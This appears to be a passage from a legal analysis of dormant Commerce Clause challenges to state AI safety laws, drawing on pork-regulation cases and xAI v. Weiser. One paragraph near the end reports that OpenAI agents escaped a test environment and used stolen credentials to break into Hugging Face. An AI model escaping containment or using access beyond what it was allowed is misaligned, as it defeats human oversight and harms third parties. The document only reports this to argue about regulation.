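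Pork companies relied on the split when they challenged Question 3, a Massachusetts law much like Proposition 12. They argued that Barrett and the four dissenters together made five votes for their *Pike* claim. In *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell* (2025), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts and nearby states, rejected that argument. It reasoned that Barrett had voted to dismiss despite finding a substantial burden, and that the burdens and benefits in Massachusetts were indistinguishable from those in California. This reasoning settles little about a law with different benefits.

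The First Circuit also quoted the Ninth Circuit's modest reading of *Ross* in *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025). According to that decision, the justices agreed that a challenger must show a substantial burden before any balancing, although no single opinion on the point had a majority. California's federal courts are in the Ninth Circuit, so a developer suing there over SB 53 would have to meet this threshold.

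### *Pike* claims since 2023

Challengers have mostly lost under *Pike*. The Sixth Circuit observed in 2023 that the Supreme Court had not used it to invalidate a law in more than 30 years, and the Ninth and First Circuits have since repeated the remark.

The Massachusetts companies, unlike the producers in *Ross*, also alleged discrimination. They said that no Massachusetts farmer was using the banned crates when the law passed, so the burden fell on outsiders. The First Circuit relied on *Exxon* to hold that a neutral law does not discriminate merely because it affects more businesses from other states. Challengers could make a similar argument against an AI law that happened to cover only out-of-state developers, but it would probably fail for the same reason.

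The companies asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and twenty-four states supported them, arguing that the law would increase the cost of raising a sow from between $1,600 and $2,500 to $3,400. Massachusetts replied that the companies had produced no evidence of enormous costs, as The New Lede's *Supreme Court denies pork industry appeal of animal welfare law* (2026) reports. The Court turned the case down on June 30, 2026. The docket for the US Supreme Court's *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell* (2026) records that Alito and Kavanaugh would have heard it, but four votes were required. Triumph Foods' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) had raised the dormant Commerce Clause, but the Court does not endorse a lower court's ruling by refusing to hear a case.

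A year earlier the Court had also refused to hear the Iowa Pork Producers Association's challenge to Proposition 12. The group had lost at the Ninth Circuit in *Iowa Pork Producers Association v. Rob Bonta*, an unpublished decision that does not bind later panels.

Gorsuch wrote that experience might yield new facts about the burden, and some have emerged. RFD-TV's *Supreme Court rejects Prop-12 petition from the Iowa Pork Producers Association* reports that studies found California pork prices had risen 20% since the rules took effect. In Gorsuch's view, that cost does not count if Californians bear it. In the Massachusetts case, the First Circuit cited a brief from Niman Ranch, a rival pork business that supported the state. The brief noted that Tyson Foods had conceded that the California law did not harm its operations and that Seaboard Foods had reported higher sales, though Niman Ranch's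 selection of evidence is hardly neutral.

The Trump administration sued California over its rules for egg-laying hens, relying on preemption, not *Pike*. A federal judge ruled against the administration in March 2026 because the Justice Department had not shown that the rules caused it a constitutional injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Fends Off Trump Administration Suit Over Egg Prices* (2026). The AI Litigation Task Force might face the same objection if it sues a state in the federal government's name.

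Proposition 12 exempts sales made on the premises of federally inspected slaughterhouses in California. Triumph Foods, a Missouri company with no such plant in the state, brought a *Pike* claim arguing that the exemption favours processors that have one. Judge Christina Snyder rejected the claim in March 2026 because the company had not plausibly alleged a significant burden, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Rob Bonta et al* (2026), but she let the company amend its complaint.

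On July 13 she allowed the revised claim to proceed. Neeley (2026), in *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*, quotes her reasoning that Triumph now alleged a structural disadvantage for processors without a Californian plant, rather than a neutral shift of business from one interstate supplier to another, as in *Exxon*. She held that *Ross* did not foreclose such a claim. Although she analysed it as a burden, it is close to a claim of discrimination. Such a claim offers little help to an AI developer unless a state's law similarly favours companies with facilities there.

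Triumph's chief executive called the ruling the first to let any challenge to Proposition 12 proceed. Even if Triumph wins, most of the law might survive, as it did in Massachusetts, where the trial court found an identical exception unconstitutional and removed only that exception. Ralph Henry of Humane World for Animals, which is helping to defend Proposition 12, told The New Lede (*Court narrows meat industry lawsuit over California’s animal welfare law*, 2026) that Triumph had not identified a single sale under the exception. If there have been none, Triumph will find it hard to prove that the exception substantially burdens anyone.

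## Perault's argument against state AI laws, and the replies

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that several state AI bills may violate the dormant Commerce Clause even after *Ross*. In their view, the bills impose heavy costs on out-of-state developers, who, unlike pork producers, cannot avoid them, and the required paperwork does little to improve safety. They conclude that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses of AI within their borders. Their firm, a16z, invests in AI companies.

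The essay appeared on September 2, 2025, before SB 53 became law and before New York amended the RAISE Act. It discusses the original RAISE bill, Colorado's SB 205, which is a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and a California bill, AB 1018. AB 1018 would require developers to test whether their systems are likely to have unequal effects on different groups, submit to outside audits and make detailed disclosures. Only the RAISE Act is a frontier AI law, and its text has since changed a great deal.

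### How much the laws cost

Perault and Ramaswamy expect safety protocols, testing and audits to take money and staff away from building products. They worry most about Little Tech, their name for startups and small or open-source developers, because a startup may not have a general counsel.

They do not estimate what any of the laws would cost a developer. They cite a legislative committee's warning that AB 1018 might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure is for California's local agencies, so it has little bearing on interstate commerce. They also cite a study that found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones under Europe's privacy law. This supports their claim that paperwork favours big firms, but the privacy law applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while the frontier AI laws cover a handful of developers.

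There appears to be no published estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a developer. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. A 2026 Fortune commentary, *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, reports that the startup PerceptIn faced compliance costs of more than $344,000 per project and later closed, but those costs did not come from either law. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls estimates of AI compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". Its author instead tried asking chatbots to play compliance officers.

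Available evidence suggests that SB 53's compliance costs are modest. Leading developers already publish "system cards" or "model cards" describing their models and the tests they ran. Developers can meet the law's transparency duty by including the required information in these documents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also report to the state, usually every three months, on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of heavy burdens and exposed trade secrets, but Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that companies may redact proprietary details from their published frameworks.

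### Whether the laws reach Little Tech

The Little Tech argument was weak even against the original RAISE bill, which applied only to companies that met a $100 million threshold for computing costs. Nearly all of those companies would have had lawyers. Perault and Ramaswamy object that the threshold counts computing done outside New York, but they do not discuss how many startups it exempts. They also claim that the state proposals would bind every open-source developer, but New York's would not have.

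The argument is weaker still now that the heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Experts cited in *SB 53 FAQs*, a post about an earlier draft, estimated that a training run large enough to be covered would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. A startup that has never paid for such a run has no duties under these laws.

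The exception is a well-funded young lab with little revenue, which may still have to produce transparency and incident reports in California and New York. Startups could also suffer indirectly if a law discouraged large companies from releasing the open-weight models that startups build on. The original RAISE Act might have done this by banning some releases, but a duty to publish a safety framework is much less likely to discourage them.

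Perault and Ramaswamy also suggest that large companies may use regulation to keep out challengers from other states. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Big firms may welcome rules that they can easily afford. But Illinois placed the duties on those firms and not on their smaller rivals, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has its headquarters there, so the law seems unlikely to be an attempt to protect local business.

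### Leaving the state, splitting production or passing on the cost

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers often lack the options Justice Gorsuch thought pig farmers had, which were to leave a state, split their production or pass on costs.

Perault and Ramaswamy's argument about leaving a state is convincing for open-weight models but much less so for services a developer runs itself and can block by location. Allon Kedem, one of three appellate lawyers on a panel Perault hosted (a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*), made the same distinction. Perault and Ramaswamy add that people could easily evade a licence that banned use in New York, and that such a ban might raise consumer-protection or antitrust problems.

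The law firm Arnold & Porter made a similar distinction in a memo for the American Innovators Network, a group that campaigns for Little Tech. The memo, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), treats a law as more vulnerable if it applies to a developer whose tool reached the state only through the actions of others. The firm thinks a *Pike* claim is "relatively unlikely to succeed" if the developer can use geofencing to keep its product out. The best challenger would therefore be an open-weight developer, although one covered by the frontier AI laws would have paid for an enormous training run and would hardly be small.

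On splitting production, Perault and Ramaswamy correctly note that a developer could not comply by publishing a risk statement in New York alone. But the developer does not need to, because one national framework can probably satisfy all three states, with an ownership filing for New York and an audit for Illinois. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that even the early California and New York drafts had similar triggers for reporting incidents.

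Kevin Frazier returns to his argument about training in an essay with Adam Thierer for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They add that no lab can afford to train a model to two standards, and that even a small change in training can alter a model's answers. They contrast this with farming, where they say one state's rules do not affect how crops grow elsewhere. However, the pork producers alleged that one state's rules did affect farms in other states, and they still lost. Frazier and Thierer accept that the final New York and California laws are more moderate than earlier versions, but they want Congress to replace them with federal standards.

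Thomas Farlow, a Vanderbilt law student, argues in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”* that state AI laws could together create a patchwork messy enough to halt AI development, and that a court would almost certainly find such a burden excessive. A court probably would, but Farlow offers no evidence that the laws come close to having that effect. *Pike* also compares the burden and benefits of the law being challenged, so New York could reasonably object if a court counted the burden of Tennessee's rules against New York's law. The Harvard Law Review essay on the executive order replies that variety among state laws does not prove a burden, and that a challenger needs concrete evidence that complying is infeasible or excessively costly. Farlow's concern would become more serious if New York's regulator used its rulemaking power to require something that California or Illinois forbade.

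Perault and Ramaswamy point out that all the leading developers offer free models, and cannot pass costs on to users of those models by raising the price. But the same companies sell subscriptions and business access, where they can recover the costs. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that a judge might treat free access as merely a company's preferred way of operating, which the dormant Commerce Clause does not protect. They answer that New York could then end free access for every American. Losing free access would be a serious burden, but publishing a safety framework is unlikely to cost enough to cause it. Arnold & Porter thinks a developer might have to show that it could not switch to advertising or paid access.

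### What the essay gets wrong about *Ross*

Gorsuch's discussion of the farmers' choices comes from a part of his opinion that only four justices, including him, supported. Perault and Ramaswamy attribute it to a majority. They also write that the four dissenters would have invalidated Proposition 12, but those justices would have sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. Arnold & Porter makes the same mistake about the majority but describes the dissent correctly. Paul Mezzina, another lawyer on a16z's panel, correctly said that four justices took this view of the burden and five disagreed. He added that lower courts might still have to follow the four because of the rule for reading divided decisions.

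The correct count helps challengers more than the essay's reading does. Under that reading, an AI developer must show that it lacks the choices the farmers had. But five justices found the alleged burden on the pork industry substantial despite those choices. A developer with evidence of similar effects across a national market could therefore argue that its burden is substantial too, even if it could in theory leave the state. It would then need to persuade a judge that the law's burdens and benefits can be weighed against each other, since Justice Barrett voted against the producers only because she thought those of California's pork law could not be.

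The five votes in Ross are still far from enough to win. Pork companies relied on them in the First Circuit and lost. The pork producers in Ross also alleged hundreds of millions of dollars in costs, while nobody has estimated the cost of SB 53.

William Jay, the third panelist, suggested a challenge to disclosure laws that depends less on cost. He said some of these laws forbid a developer to release a model anywhere until it has filed paperwork with one state. Even if the paperwork is cheap, the developer needs that state's permission to do business in the others. This criticism fits California's SB 53 better than New York's final law, because SB 53's requirement to publish a transparency report before a release has no territorial limit.

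### Whether the paperwork makes anyone safer

Perault and Ramaswamy also dispute the local benefits that courts weigh against the burden on interstate commerce under *Pike*. They claim that nothing in AB 1018 or the RAISE Act strengthens protection against harmful AI, because a malicious developer could build a compliance department and carry on. If they are right, even a moderate burden might look excessive. Mezzina told the panel that judges look for severe burdens or far-fetched benefits, and gave the example of Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks. The Supreme Court struck down the ban partly because it did not believe those trucks were more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed.

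The claim does not fit the RAISE bill that Perault and Ramaswamy were criticising. They quote its requirement that developers put in place safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they warn that the bill could stop a developer from releasing a model at all. A ban on releasing dangerous models is a safety measure, whatever its other faults. The claim fits the final law better because that law has no such ban, but without the ban the law is also much less of a burden.

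They also object that rules about technology go out of date. A child-safety law from 1998, for instance, lists fax as a valid way for parents to give consent. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey instead considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following it. California can therefore hold a company to its published promises. This is a benefit if the promises are specific, but a company can promise very little, as xAI does in its cursory framework.

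Nobody seems to have measured whether published frameworks prevent harm. In a *Pike* case this uncertainty favours the state, since the challenger has to show that the burden clearly exceeds the benefits.

### Regulating harmful uses instead

Perault and Ramaswamy propose that states instead punish fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses of AI. They mention a New York proposal to impose liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. A law like this raises few Commerce Clause problems because it applies where the victim is. It works well when the state can find the wrongdoer and remedy the harm afterwards.

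It works less well for the disasters that the frontier AI laws address. A penalty can't undo deaths, and there may be no human wrongdoer to punish. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had set out to misuse the agents. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes the incident and a letter in which 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight that would leave the states a role.

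The incident gives states a reason to care about how developers test models elsewhere, because the damage can cross state lines before anyone has released the model. But cross-border damage weakens part of the states' defence under *Pike*, where courts count a law's local benefits. If an audit required by Illinois prevents a cyberattack, most of the people it protects probably live in other states, though a court could still count the protection of Illinois residents.

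The dormant Commerce Clause does not itself distinguish between developing a product and using it. In *Ross*, California influenced how farmers produced pork by regulating its sale, and the Court allowed it. Perault and Ramaswamy's proposed division of work between Congress and the states is reasonable policy, but the Constitution does not require it.

### The missing evidence

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to do *Pike* balancing well, a problem their first essay largely passed over. They also doubt that courts know what "clearly excessive" means. If $2 of cost for each $1 of benefit is acceptable, they ask, what about $3 or $4? Both points make it harder to accept their earlier claim that the costs of many state AI bills "far outweigh" the benefits.

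They propose that legislatures attach a statement to every AI bill estimating its costs and benefits and explaining why they rejected cheaper alternatives. Reviews every six to twelve months would check the estimates against results. Companies could report their costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, would analyse state laws that the attorney general or commerce secretary considers too burdensome. Federal and state lawyers would present the findings to judges, who would receive training in cost-benefit analysis.

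Better data would help with some of what troubled Gorsuch. A court could learn what an audit costs and whether it led a developer to fix anything. But a judge can't determine from data how much money a state should spend to make a very unlikely catastrophe slightly less likely. That depends on how much risk to accept, a choice Gorsuch would leave to elected representatives.

The proposed statements may even strengthen his position. If a legislature had already published its estimates and considered the alternatives, a judge would have less reason to repeat that weighing. The federal reviews are more questionable, since officials who wanted to challenge a law would choose which laws to examine. They have also been slow to start. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, complained in June that the Commerce Department's review of state AI laws was overdue. The proposals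 are most useful for writing better laws, and they do not show that judges should strike down more state laws.

### *xAI v. Weiser*

The first chance to test these arguments came on April 9, 2026, when Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado Attorney General Philip Weiser over SB 205. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six claims under the Commerce Clause, the First Amendment, due process and equal protection. SB 205 was a plausible target for the Commerce Clause claim because it was not expressly limited to conduct or sales in Colorado.

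The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24 but relied on equal protection. SB 205 exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the department argued that the law would push companies to take race and sex into account. LexisNexis (2026) describes the department's intervention as the administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law. Relying on equal protection had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act gives the federal government a right to join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. The government also avoided having to defend a theory about interstate commerce after *Ross*.

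Three days later, a magistrate judge approved the parties' agreement to halt enforcement. Colorado may not begin an investigation or enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The Washington Legal Foundation counted the case as a win for the AI Litigation Task Force, but the court had not decided any of the constitutional claims.

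Colorado repealed SB 205 on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the law shifts attention from the technology to its outcomes, which is closer to what Perault and Ramaswamy recommend. But around the time of an October 26 hearing, businesses asked Weiser to revise his proposed rules and allow more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

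The suit has survived the repeal because the halt also covers any replacement passed in the same session, and xAI may amend its complaint. As of mid-November, the company had not asked for an injunction. Its Commerce Clause claim may be harder to make if the new law is more closely tied to effects on people in Colorado.

No court appears to have ruled on a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to an AI law, and no one appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. xAI has two other cases against state AI laws. One challenges Minnesota's ban on technology that generates fake nude images of people, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims. The other, before the Ninth Circuit, challenges a separate California law on disclosing training data, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. In both cases the trial court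 refused to block the law, and xAI appealed.
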